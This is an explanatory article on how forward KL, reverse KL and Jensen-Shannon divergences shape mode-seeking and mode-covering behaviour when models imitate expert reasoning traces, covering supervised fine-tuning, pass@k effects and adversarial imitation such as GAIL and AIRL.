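# Mode-seeking and mode-covering divergences when imitating expert reasoning with several valid solutions

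## Several valid solutions to one problem, and how a divergence scores an imitation of them

In imitation learning, a model learns a task from recorded examples of an expert doing it. The expert may be a driver, a person guiding a robot arm, a crowd of mathematicians or a stronger AI model. The model receives no score for success and no statement of the goal. Training only adjusts it until its behavior resembles the recordings. Researchers developed most of the methods for driving and robotics, and they now use several of them to teach large language models to reason, with step-by-step solutions as the recordings.

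An expert who solves the same problem in different ways on different days is best described by a probability distribution over solutions, and so is a language model, whose output varies from one sample to the next. The usual measure of how closely the model resembles the expert is a divergence, a number that is zero when the two distributions agree and positive when they don't. Different divergences rank imperfect copies differently. A model that cannot copy its expert exactly might keep every method but also produce some nonsense, or keep a single method and write it cleanly. Which of these happens depends partly on the divergence in the training objective, though how much it depends on this is disputed.

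### Traces, modes and blends

Two solvers can find the distance from the origin to the line 3x + 4y = 25 in different ways. One uses algebra to minimize x² + y², the squared distance from the origin to a point on the line. Substituting y = (25 − 3x)/4 gives a quadratic in x whose smallest value is 25, at x = 3, so the distance is 5. The other draws the right triangle that the line forms with the axes. Its legs are 25/3 and 25/4, and its hypotenuse is 125/12. The distance is the triangle's height measured from the hypotenuse, which equals the product of the legs divided by the hypotenuse, or 5.

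A trace is a complete written solution, including its steps and final answer. For a language model, this is a chain of thought and its answer. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over traces for each problem. The expert is also a distribution over traces. If 60 of 100 solvers use algebra, algebraic traces have a total probability of 0.60 under the expert. A mode is a cluster of traces that share a solution method and have substantial probability under the expert. Two algebraic solutions with different wording belong to the same mode.

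Some traces belong to no mode. The algebraic route works with a squared distance, so it ends with a square root, while the geometric route ends with the length itself. A trace that does the algebra correctly but stops where the geometric solution would, before taking the square root, gives the answer 25. Each of its lines belongs to some valid solution, but the trace as a whole is wrong. This is called blending, or mode averaging. In robotics the averaging can be literal. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and a learner that steers between the two and hits it.

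Something close to a blend turns up in the output of real language models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, reproduce an answer by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to a contest problem about two overlapping triangles in a regular hexagon. The model subtracted corner triangles and reached the right area, 15√3/32. It then switched to coordinates to check the result, got lost among inconsistent vertices, and finished with 3√3/8. (Nothing ties that slip to imitation training. It is just what a mixture of two methods can look like in writing.)

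Yang and colleagues grouped human solutions to 80 American competition problems by the decisive step in each argument and counted 217 strategies, or modes, an average of 2.71 per problem. The average depends on the choice of problems, since the team deliberately included some with only one recorded solution. One of the problems asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green ones. Some solvers count the towers separately for each color of the leftover cube and get 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. Others notice that putting the leftover cube on top turns each tower into a different arrangement of all nine cubes, so the answer is the number of such arrangements, which is also 1,260.

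Deciding whether two solutions belong to different modes takes some judgment. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, count two solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools (such as algebraic versus geometric), in how they set the problem up, or in the viewpoint they take. Two annotators each labeled the same 80 pairs of correct solutions and agreed on 80% of them. Automatic measures of textual difference do worse. Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of setup whatever the method, with a median word overlap of about 61%, and a rewording can score as a bigger change than a new method.

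Whether a policy needs all the modes is debatable. Ke and colleagues hold that imitating any one of them is enough in many tasks, and that seems right for a car approaching an obstacle. Reasoning models, though, often get several attempts, and a common measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled traces is correct. Lee and colleagues compared equally large sets of sampled solutions that differed only in how many approaches they covered. The sets with more approaches did better on pass@k and on two other ways of using many samples, but only when the model could successfully carry out the alternative approaches.

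### Variety within a problem and across problems

All of this concerns variety among solutions to one problem. A training set can contain many different problems and still show only one way of solving each. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) call variety within a problem intra-problem diversity and variety across problems inter-problem diversity, and note that most work on selecting training data has focused on the second. They had a language model judge how much the solutions differed for each of 1,600 mathematics problems with at least ten candidate solutions. For 58% of the problems, all the solutions followed essentially one strategy.

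Those problems have no second mode to keep or lose. The distinction also matters for reading results, because the divergences below compare expert and policy on one problem at a time and then average over problems. A model that always uses algebra on one problem and always uses geometry on the next looks versatile across the test set, but if the experts used both methods on both problems, it has lost a mode on each.

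### Three divergences and what they charge for

The expert gives each trace a probability p, and the policy gives it a probability q. The sums run over all traces for one problem, and the logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

- Forward KL = KL(expert ‖ policy) = Σ p ln(p/q)
- Reverse KL = KL(policy ‖ expert) = Σ q ln(q/p)
- Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) = ½ KL(expert ‖ m) + ½ KL(policy ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

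Forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages over the expert's traces. If the expert sometimes writes a trace to which the policy gives zero probability, the ratio p/q is infinite, and so is the divergence. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own traces, and it is infinite if the policy sometimes writes a trace that the expert never would. Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence averages over both, but it compares each distribution with their equal mixture. The mixture is positive wherever either distribution is, so JS stays finite. Its maximum is ln 2, about 0.69.

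Several papers treat errors that leave the divergence finite as carrying almost no penalty. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, argues that under reverse KL a trace with q = 0 contributes nothing, so a policy can collapse onto one mode "without penalty". *CoT* (2018), on text generation, makes the corresponding point about forward KL and samples that lie off the data. This is correct for each term alone, but probabilities must sum to one, so probability removed from some traces is added to others. Suppose a policy drops a mode to which the expert gave probability m, and otherwise keeps the expert's proportions. Every remaining trace is then 1/(1 − m) times as likely as under the expert, and reverse KL is ln(1/(1 − m)). For a mode with probability 0.39, that is 0.49 nats. For a rare method with probability 0.05, it is only 0.05 nats, so "without penalty" is close to true in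 that case.

The same arithmetic gives the forward KL penalty for wasted probability. The table applies to a policy that makes only the named error and otherwise copies the expert's proportions.

| Divergence | Average over | Cost of dropping a mode of expert probability m | Cost of putting probability w on traces the expert never writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | expert traces | infinite | ln(1/(1 − w)) |
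| Reverse KL | policy traces | ln(1/(1 − m)) | infinite |
| JS | both, against their mixture | finite, at most ln 2 | equal to the cost of dropping a mode when w = m |

This is why the literature calls forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. Forward KL favors a policy that gives probability to every expert mode, even if some probability also goes to bad traces. Reverse KL favors a policy that stays inside some of the expert's modes, even if it drops others. Both labels describe a tendency of the objective, while mode collapse is an outcome in which the policy produces only one or a few of the expert's modes. Mode collapse can have causes unrelated to the divergence.

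All three quantities are f-divergences. Each is defined by a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and equals Σ q f(p/q), the average under the policy q of f applied to the density ratio p/q. The function f(u) = u ln u gives forward KL, f(u) = −ln u gives reverse KL, and f(u) = ½[u ln u − (u + 1) ln((1 + u)/2)] gives JS. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) uses the α-divergences, a subfamily in which the objective changes continuously from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1.

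The divergences also differ in what information training requires. Minimizing forward KL requires only expert traces and the policy's own probabilities, both of which are available. It amounts to maximizing the likelihood of the expert traces, which is called behavior cloning, or supervised fine-tuning for language models. Reverse KL and JS require the expert's probability for traces the policy wrote, which is unknown. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, points out that the finite sample of expert traces can't supply these probabilities, since any policy trace missing from it would be assigned zero probability, making reverse KL infinite. Adversarial methods instead estimate the density ratio between expert and policy by training a discriminator, a classifier that tells their traces apart.

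### The example in numbers

Suppose the expert solves the distance problem by algebra with probability 0.60 and by geometry with probability 0.39, and writes an invalid blend of the two with probability 0.01. We compare a collapsed policy, which almost always uses algebra, with two policies that spread their probability and write the blend too often.

| Policy | Algebra | Geometry | Blend | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS |
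|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.44 | 0.138 |
| Spread | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.098 |
| Spread, more blending | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.39 | 0.169 |

Lower scores are better. Forward KL favors the spread policy, which scores 0.31 nats against the collapsed policy's 1.13. Geometry adds 0.39 × ln(0.39/0.01) = 1.43 nats to the collapsed policy's score, and algebra subtracts 0.29. Reverse KL favors the collapsed policy, which scores 0.44 against the spread policy's 0.78. The blend adds the most to the spread policy's score, 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.01) = 1.02. Moving the collapsed policy's remaining 0.01 of probability on geometry to algebra would make its forward KL infinite but raise its reverse KL only from 0.44 to 0.50.

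Forward KL can favor a policy that writes nonsense 30% of the time. It penalizes the nonsense only indirectly, because the policy has less probability left for the traces the expert wrote.

JS sides with forward KL on the first comparison, 0.098 to 0.138. Raise the share of blends from 0.30 to 0.45, though, and JS changes sides: the spread policy now scores 0.169, worse than the collapsed one. Neither KL changes its ranking. The last row of the earlier table explains the switch. JS is symmetric, so dropping a mode of probability 0.39 costs about as much as wasting 0.39 on blends, and the policy with the smaller error wins. (The rule is exact only when each policy makes a single clean error. Here the switch does come at about 0.39, if the spread policy keeps algebra and geometry in the expert's proportions.)

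This partly settles a disagreement about JS. Huszár fitted a one-peaked model to data with several peaks and found that minimizing JS behaved more like minimizing reverse KL. Ke and colleagues found that JS behaved like forward KL in a small test with three actions. Their expert plays actions a and b equally often and never plays c. The learner must choose among always playing a, always playing b, and a mixed policy that plays a and b equally but sometimes plays c. Minimizing reverse KL selected a pure policy, while minimizing forward KL or JS selected the mixed one. However, working through the arithmetic shows that minimizing JS selects the mixed policy only if that policy plays c less than half the time. This threshold equals the expert's probability of playing the action that a pure policy omits. Ke and colleagues write that JS "may fall into either behavior class", which is the safer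 summary of the two papers.

### When the choice of divergence matters at all

In the example, the policy had to be one of three bad copies. If it could take any three probabilities, all three divergences would have the same optimum, because only (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) scores zero under each of them. An expert distribution is called realizable if the policy class can reproduce it exactly. For a realizable expert, all of these objectives have the same optimum, which includes all the expert's modes. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) relies on the same fact, that any divergence is at its minimum once the policy matches the demonstrations perfectly. "Seeking" and "covering" therefore describe what happens when training ends with the divergence above zero, because of limited capacity, limited data or unfinished optimization.

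In the textbook case, the policy has too little capacity to represent all of the expert's solutions. Suppose the expert's actions form two equal peaks at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the policy is a single Gaussian. Minimizing forward KL matches the mean and variance, so the best fit is centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 3.04. It puts about 38% of its probability between −1.5 and 1.5, where the expert puts about 0.1%. Minimizing reverse KL fits the Gaussian to one of the peaks, as *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) describes for modes that lie far apart. *f-GAN* (2016) reports this kind of experiment with several divergences and concludes that the choice strongly influences the learned model when the model class does not contain the true distribution.

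GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, repeated the Gaussian fit and then gave the policy a free probability for every outcome. Both KLs then recovered both peaks. They count large pretrained models as flexible in this sense, but their demonstration uses a small table of probabilities, so applying it to language models is an analogy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that language models are more like the Gaussian. A model can concentrate on one valid output by learning one likely token (a word or piece of a word) at each position, but to match a whole distribution over valid outputs, it has to get the proportions right at every point where solutions branch.

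Both can be right, at different scales. A language model could easily represent a 60/39 split for the distance problem alone. But it cannot exactly match the proportions over tens of thousands of problems, because they differ from problem to problem and there are no recordings for the problems it will be given later. A policy with one method per problem, by contrast, is always easy to represent.

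The mode-seeking and mode-covering labels do not always hold, even under limited capacity. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows that when a student model is trained to imitate a teacher model, reverse KL and the generalized forms of JS become equivalent to forward KL as the teacher's distribution becomes flat, and so lose their mode-seeking tendency. The paper's experiments with large language models did not show the resulting extra spread on average, so the equivalence looks like a limiting case, at least for the models tested.

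Limited data can remove a mode before any divergence is computed. If each problem has one recorded trace, there is a 61% chance that the trace for the example contains no geometric solution. With three traces the chance is still 23%, and with ten it is under 1%. A policy that copied such a sample perfectly would have zero divergence from it but might still lack a method that 39 in 100 experts use.

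Unfinished optimization matters most for objectives that average over the policy's own traces. Suppose training starts from the collapsed policy, which writes a geometric solution once in a hundred attempts. About 53% of the time, a batch of 64 samples contains no geometric solution, so the optimizer has no example of geometry to reinforce. The full expert distribution still minimizes exact reverse KL if the policy class contains it, but a training run that stops early may never reach it.

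## Behavior cloning on expert traces: forward KL and its limits

Behavior cloning, which for language models is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), maximizes the likelihood of the expert traces. One line of algebra shows why this minimizes forward KL:

KL(expert ‖ policy) = Σ p ln p − Σ p ln q

The first sum depends only on the expert, so training cannot change it. The second is the average log-probability that the policy gives to expert traces, and raising it lowers the divergence. Nobody knows p, but the recorded traces are samples from it, so averaging ln q over them estimates the second sum. Ke and colleagues give the same derivation for robots, where the probability of a trajectory also includes the physics of the environment, which cancels because it is the same for expert and learner.

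The SFT loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ p ln q. Even a perfect copy of a varied expert has a positive loss, equal to the expert's own entropy, which measures how unpredictable its solutions are. In the distance problem, with its 60/39 split between algebra and geometry, this entropy is 0.72 nats.

A language model writes a trace one token at a time. The probability of the trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the problem and everything written so far. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and forward KL splits up the same way:

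KL(expert ‖ policy) = Σₜ (average over expert prefixes of KL(expert's next token ‖ policy's next token))

All the prefixes in this formula come from the expert, so training never covers what the policy does after its own mistakes. Liu's course notes, *Imitation Learning*, give the standard worst-case result: if a cloned policy errs at a rate ε on the expert's states, its total cost over T steps can grow as T²ε. Having the expert correct the policy on the states the policy itself reaches reduces this toward Tε.

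### How cloning steers into the obstacle

The racing driver who passes an obstacle on either side is the standard example of cloning gone wrong. Say the driver steers 30 degrees left half the time and 30 degrees right half the time. The policy is a neural network that outputs one steering angle μ, with Gaussian noise of fixed width σ around it. For an action a,

ln q(a) = −(a − μ)²/(2σ²) + constant

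so maximizing likelihood means minimizing squared error, and the best μ is the average of the recorded angles, which is zero. Driving straight at the obstacle has an average squared error of 900. Always turning left has an error of zero on half the recordings and 3,600 on the other half, an average of 1,800. The policy that crashes every time gets half the loss of the policy that never crashes.

A bigger network doesn't help, because more layers let the steering angle depend on the scene in more complicated ways but still give one angle per scene. Liu distinguishes a network's ability to compute complicated features of a situation from its output distribution's ability to represent several valid actions. A mixture of Gaussians can represent both turns, as can a diffusion model or a model that predicts discretized steering values. These models are still trained with likelihood, or something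 close to it.

Discrete actions alone do not prevent a policy from interpolating between modes. Ke and colleagues scored every policy in a small class on a three-by-three grid with an undesirable center square, using expert demonstrations with more than one mode. The policy with the lowest forward KL interpolated between the modes, while the one with the lowest reverse KL stayed with one mode. An exact copy of the expert would have had a forward KL of zero, so the interpolation must have occurred because the policy class did not contain such a copy.

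### Why a next-token policy need not blend

A language model's output layer, a softmax, gives each token its own probability. If every algebraic solution to the distance problem starts with "Substitute" and every geometric one with "Draw", then, leaving aside the expert's rare blends, the first token's distribution only has to match the 60/39 split, which a softmax can do exactly. No token lies halfway between "Substitute" and "Draw", so the policy can't average them. Once the policy has written "Draw", only geometric traces determine the loss on what comes next, because only they contain that prefix. The same is true of algebraic traces after "Substitute".

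A policy can still blend solutions when it fails to distinguish two prefixes. An algebraic solution that reaches 25 still needs a square root, while a geometric one is finished at 5. If the policy couldn't distinguish a distance from a squared distance in the number it had just written, it would minimize forward KL by taking a root 61% of the time and stopping 39% of the time in both situations. Then 39% of the algebraic solutions would end at 25, 61% of the geometric ones would end at √5, and nearly half of all traces would be wrong. This confusion adds about 0.66 nats per trace to the loss. That is a large penalty for a single position, so a capable model will probably learn the distinction. A subtler confusion that affects few traces adds much less and could survive training.

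Much of the literature on distillation, in which a student model imitates a teacher, still relies on the Gaussian picture. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates forward and reverse KL with a two-peaked teacher and a one-peaked student of limited capacity. *Identify, Isolate, and Purge* (2025) applies the picture to the outputs of large vision-language models, arguing that forward KL makes the student put probability in the empty regions between the teacher's modes. *KDFP* (2026) calls forward KL "mean-seeking" and associates it with diverse but potentially nonsensical responses.

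*Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this, arguing that neither the mean-seeking nor the mode-seeking label fits language models, because both KLs have the same optimum and students trained with either one converge to it after enough epochs (passes through the training data). Before that point, forward KL mainly fits the teacher's most likely tokens, and reverse KL mainly fits the unlikely ones. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) responds that this equivalence requires a student with enough capacity and exact optimization, which are rare when the vocabulary is large and the student is much smaller than the teacher.

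Both arguments seem right. A softmax has no empty space between tokens, so the image of a student stranded between two peaks is misleading. But a student of limited capacity still has to put its errors somewhere. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) says that forward KL can make such a student's distribution overly diffuse, and this is a better description of the risk. The same tendency has a useful side: *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) notes that token-level forward KL encourages the student to keep several plausible continuations when the teacher has them. (In distillation the teacher's full next-token probabilities are often available. SFT on recorded traces sees only the one token that the expert happened to write.)

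### Small leaks in long traces

Diffuseness is hard to see in the training loss. Suppose a policy copies the expert exactly, except that at every position it puts a total probability of 0.001 on tokens the expert would never write there. This raises the loss by −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, per token. Over a 500-token trace the increase is about 0.5 nats, less than the confusion above adds. Yet the chance that a sampled trace of that length contains at least one of these tokens is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. At 5,000 tokens, a more typical length for a model trained to reason at length, the chance is over 99%.

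Some such tokens are harmless changes of wording, and a model that reasons at length may correct its errors. But training has covered only expert prefixes, so the demonstrations show how to continue after an error only if the experts also made errors and recovered.

In practice, users of language models remove many of these leaks when they sample. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which sharpens each next-token distribution somewhat, and with a top-p threshold of 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. Where the expert's token has a probability of 0.999, the threshold removes every other token. But where a token decides which method the policy uses, the threshold can remove a whole method. If the first token decides between three methods with probabilities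 of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the first two together exceed 90%, so the policy never uses the third, even if it covered all three after training.

### One recorded solution per problem

SFT minimizes forward KL to the training set, which has only one mode per problem if each problem has one recorded trace. A policy that always writes the recorded trace achieves the minimum loss of zero, so complete mode collapse is optimal even though forward KL is mode-covering.

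The policy can avoid this because it can't predict which method each problem's recording will use. If 60 of every 99 similar problems come with an algebraic solution and 39 with a geometric one, a policy that has learned what the problems have in common, without memorizing individual recordings, does best by predicting a 60/39 split. All of its variety on a new problem comes from generalizing across problems in this way. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* reports that after supervised fine-tuning, a language model's entropy matches the cross-entropy loss it was trained to minimize. We would therefore expect variety to fall as memorization lowers the training loss.

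Memorization becomes easier with every pass through the data. Dang and colleagues cite a known result that when a simple linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, gradient descent keeps increasing its weights without limit, and its predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. They suspect something similar happens in large reasoning models, though they prove it only for the linear case. As the policy memorizes the expert's traces, its training loss keeps falling, but its forward KL to the expert, measured on new problems, can rise.

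### What fine-tuning does to pass@k

Two 2025 studies followed this process in language models. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark and tested it on 500 others. They trained the model to give the answer directly in one experiment and on written solutions in another.

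| Training data | Epoch | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 | pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | – | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| Answers only | 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | – | 44.5% | 63.0% |
| Written solutions | 1 | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% | – | – |
| Written solutions | 3 | 9.0% | 41.6% | 61.7% | – | – |
| Written solutions | 5 | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% | – | – |

When the training data contained only answers, three more epochs raised the success rate of a single attempt but cut the chance that at least one of about 4,000 attempts succeeded by almost 20 percentage points. The model became increasingly confident in its most likely answer to each problem, and only a small portion of its confident answers were correct. The easiest training problems did the most harm. Late in the first epoch, another training step on them raised the test loss for 256 attempts.

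The effect nearly disappears when the model writes out its solutions. Between the third and fifth epochs, pass@64 fell by 0.8 points, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.6, which is hard to distinguish from no change. The large headline drop comes from a model that wrote no reasoning and so had no solution methods to lose.

If a policy solves a given problem with probability ρ per attempt, its pass@k on that problem, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ, whether the successes come from one method or five. Chen and colleagues show that on a single problem, anything that raises pass@1 also raises pass@k, so the trade-off between them appears only across problems. In their two-problem example, one model always solves the first problem and never the second, so it scores 50% for any k. Another solves each with probability 0.1, so it scores 10% on a single attempt but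 over 99% on 64 attempts. A fall in pass@k thus shows that the policy now puts nearly all its probability on wrong answers for some problems. Losing a solution method can cause this if the lost method was the one that worked, but there are other causes.

Dang and colleagues come closer to measuring the variety of solution methods. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for up to ten epochs on 30,000 reworded school and competition problems. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. They also sampled 100 traces for each test problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and counted the distinct final answers and the distinct sequences of arithmetic operations. For Gemma, both counts fell steadily with training, and the traces became more similar in meaning. By the end, the model put most of its probability on a single trace per problem.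 The sequence of operations is a reasonable stand-in for the method on problems this simple, so this is fairly direct evidence of mode collapse under behavior cloning.

The effect was weaker when the team fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, a broad collection of questions with long solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Diversity still shrank, and pass@16 and pass@32 on competition problems improved more slowly, but they never fell. Perhaps a large and varied training set is harder to memorize, but the model, the data and the test all differed from the first experiment, so the cause isn't clear.

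Both groups found remedies. Dang and colleagues averaged the weights of two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved early and late in training. The averaged model nearly recovered the lost pass@k and had a higher pass@1. Since both checkpoints came from ordinary likelihood training, the objective does not inevitably cause mode collapse.

Chen and colleagues changed the loss itself. For a planned budget of N attempts, they maximize the probability that the demonstrated answer appears at least once among N samples:

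loss = −ln(1 − (1 − q)ᴺ)

For N = 1 this loss is ordinary SFT. For larger N the gradient shrinks quickly once q exceeds about 1/N. With N = 64, the gradient for an answer that already has a probability of 0.08 is about 3% of its SFT value, so the policy keeps some probability on alternatives. On written solutions, an approximate version with N = 64 reached a pass@64 of 64.3% after five epochs, compared with 60.9% for SFT, but its pass@1 was about two points lower. The loss preserves variety but no longer minimizes forward KL exactly, so the policy is not trained to match the expert's proportions.

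### Cloning traces of uneven quality

Varied traces bring their own difficulty, even though recording more solutions per problem seems like the obvious fix. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that only copy correct expert traces with methods that learn from checking whether the model's own traces are correct. The reward is the number of tokens left in a budget of H when the trace reaches the correct answer, so it favors solutions that are both correct and quick.

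Their measure of variety, which they call heterogeneity, is the variance in the expected value of this reward due to the choice of each token, summed over the trace. Choosing between two methods that work equally well and take equally long adds nothing to it. If algebra solves the distance problem after 300 tokens of a 500-token budget and geometry after 200, the rewards are about 200 and 300, and the choice of method contributes a variance of about 2,400. Differences in method therefore count in this theory only when they lead to differences in efficiency.

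For highly heterogeneous experts, Setlur and colleagues prove that any method that only copies can fall short of the expert by an amount that scales as H/√n, where n is the number of traces. The shortfall of a simple method with a learned verifier scales as H/n, provided the starting model has a reasonable chance of producing traces clearly better than its own average. If n grows in proportion to H, the first shortfall grows as √H while the second stays bounded. The first result holds for a worst-case expert within a family of similar ones, so cloning doesn't necessarily do this badly on every data set.

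The first test of the theory was an artificial task in which a small language model, GPT2-xl, had to produce a hidden five-token sequence somewhere in its output. With the number of training problems fixed at 1,024, the gap between SFT and the expert widened as the token budget grew, while reinforcement learning stayed close to the expert up to much larger budgets. With a less heterogeneous starting model, SFT did better than reinforcement learning, mainly because the learned verifier was inaccurate.

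For mathematics, they used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They built each expert trace by joining a random number of wrong solutions and adding a correct one at the end, then used the traces for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They compared this with best-of-N, which sampled several short solutions and used a trained verifier to select one. On MATH, best-of-N was eight times as efficient as SFT in test-time tokens and six times as efficient in training data. SFT could outperform best-of-N on the problems with the lowest heterogeneity.

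The experiment is a hard test for cloning because a model that copies these stitched traces faithfully must also reproduce the wrong attempts and match how their number varies at random. It also gives best-of-N a verifier at test time that SFT lacks. Still, the experiment shows a real weakness of forward KL, which gives equal weight to every trace in the data, including the clumsy ones, so a policy that matches the expert's proportions also reproduces the expert's inefficiency.

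### Whether likelihood is the right goal

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) take this criticism further in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. A competition problem has an enormous number of correct solutions if differences in wording and punctuation count, and any one of them earns full marks. Matching how often a particular group of experts writes each one is harder than producing one, and may be impossible even when producing one is easy. In their extreme case, every answer to every question is correct, so a learner succeeds with no data. But if there are infinitely many questions, no finite number of demonstrations lets it match a particular expert's distribution of answers.

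Likelihood maximization works well under the usual assumption that the expert's behavior belongs to a limited class of policies. If the expert is also always correct, the learned policy's error rate is at most proportional to the logarithm of the size of the class, divided by the number of demonstrations. An alternative is to assume only that the rule for grading answers belongs to a limited class, with no restriction on how the expert chooses among correct answers. Likelihood maximization can fail under this assumption.

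One counterexample has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two possible grading rules. The strict rule accepts only 0, and the lenient rule accepts both. If the strict rule is the true one, every demonstration is 0, which fits both rules. The policy class contains every policy whose answers are all acceptable under one of the rules. A policy that answers 0 on the training questions and 1 on all others belongs to this class because the lenient rule accepts both answers, and no policy gives the demonstrations a higher likelihood. Yet it fails on almost every test question if the training set covers few of the questions that come up.

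This proves that some maximizer of the likelihood fails. The policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood, and a neural network trained by gradient descent would almost certainly learn that policy instead. The second counterexample doesn't depend on a tie. It restricts the policies to those that choose uniformly among the answers a rule accepts. The true rule accepts eleven answers and a false rule accepts ten, with only one answer in common, and the expert always gives that one. The false rule's policy gives it a probability of 1/10 and the true rule's policy only 1/11, so maximizing likelihood selects the false rule, and the resulting policy is wrong 90% of the time. This failure comes from the restriction to uniform policies, whereas a language model can learn that the expert always gives the same answer.

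We can therefore infer little from the counterexamples about what SFT does to an actual language model. Comparing the assumptions behind the two approaches is more interesting. Their guarantees have the same form, so the question is whether the rules for grading solutions are simpler than the habits of the people who write them. In mathematics the rules may well be simpler, since a grader can ignore style. But the theory lets experts choose a method arbitrarily for each problem, and real experts are far more regular than that. Pretraining has already taught the model a great deal about how people write solutions, though Joshi and colleagues leave open how much that knowledge matters. The bounds are also uninformative for models of realistic size. They depend on the logarithm of the class size, which is up to 32 billion for a reward model with a billion 32-bit parameters, far more than the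 number of demonstrations in the experiments above.

Their argument also assumes that one correct answer is enough. They do consider a learner that gets k attempts, and the best possible learner then needs fewer demonstrations, about a third as many with seven attempts as with one. It chooses each further answer to satisfy grading rules that its earlier answers would fail. Its answers vary because the correct grading rule is unknown, and they do not depend on the expert's proportions. Someone who wants the policy to keep both algebra and geometry, because each may succeed where the other fails, needs an intermediate policy that covers both methods without having to match their frequencies.

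The proposed algorithm, if implemented exactly, keeps a weight for every possible grading rule, which is not feasible for a neural network. Broadly, though, it alternates between finding a reward that best separates the demonstrations from the current policy's answers and finding a policy that does well on that reward. Adversarial imitation follows the same pattern, with a discriminator supplying the reward.

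## GAIL and AIRL: which divergence the discriminator's reward minimizes

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, the best-known form of adversarial imitation. GAIL adapts the idea behind generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which an image generator learns to fool a classifier that separates real images from generated ones. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, which also aims to recover a reward function that stays useful when the environment changes.

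AIRL minimizes reverse KL, as is usually stated. The divergence GAIL minimizes depends on which of two formulas converts the discriminator's output into a reward, so the usual claim that it minimizes JS is not always correct. Papers use the name GAIL for both versions.

### The adversarial loop

Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy writes a batch of traces.
2. The discriminator D trains on these and on the expert's traces. Its output lies between 0 and 1 and is high for traces that look like the expert's.
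3. A formula converts D into a reward for each of the policy's traces.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes high-reward traces more likely.

The expert takes no part in the loop beyond the original recordings, and no step requires the expert's probabilities. As before, let p be the expert's probability for a trace and q the policy's. The discriminator maximizes

Σ p ln D + Σ q ln(1 − D)

For a single trace, the derivative with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero at

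D = p/(p + q)

In the distance problem, the expert's probabilities for algebra, geometry and the blend are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the collapsed policy's are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The best discriminator D therefore outputs 0.38 for algebra, 0.975 for geometry and 0.5 for the blend. The blend's wrong answer scores higher than a correct algebraic solution because D compares only how often the expert and the policy write each trace, and they write the blend equally often.

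A real discriminator only approximates this optimum, which causes difficulties in training. The derivations below assume the discriminator is optimal, as do nearly all published claims about which divergence a method minimizes.

### Occupancy measures

A robot's trajectory can last a thousand steps, and Ho and Ermon's discriminator doesn't judge it as a whole. It judges single pairs of a state (where the robot is and how it is moving) and an action. The distribution that it compares is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy encounters each pair:

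occupancy(s, a) = π(a|s) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(the state at step t is s)

Here π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Ho and Ermon rely on a known result that every valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure has also matched the expert's policy.

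Cloning trains only on the expert's states, so its loss does not penalize a cloned driver for drifting onto the grass. Under occupancy matching, time spent on the grass counts as a difference from the expert, which the discriminator can detect.

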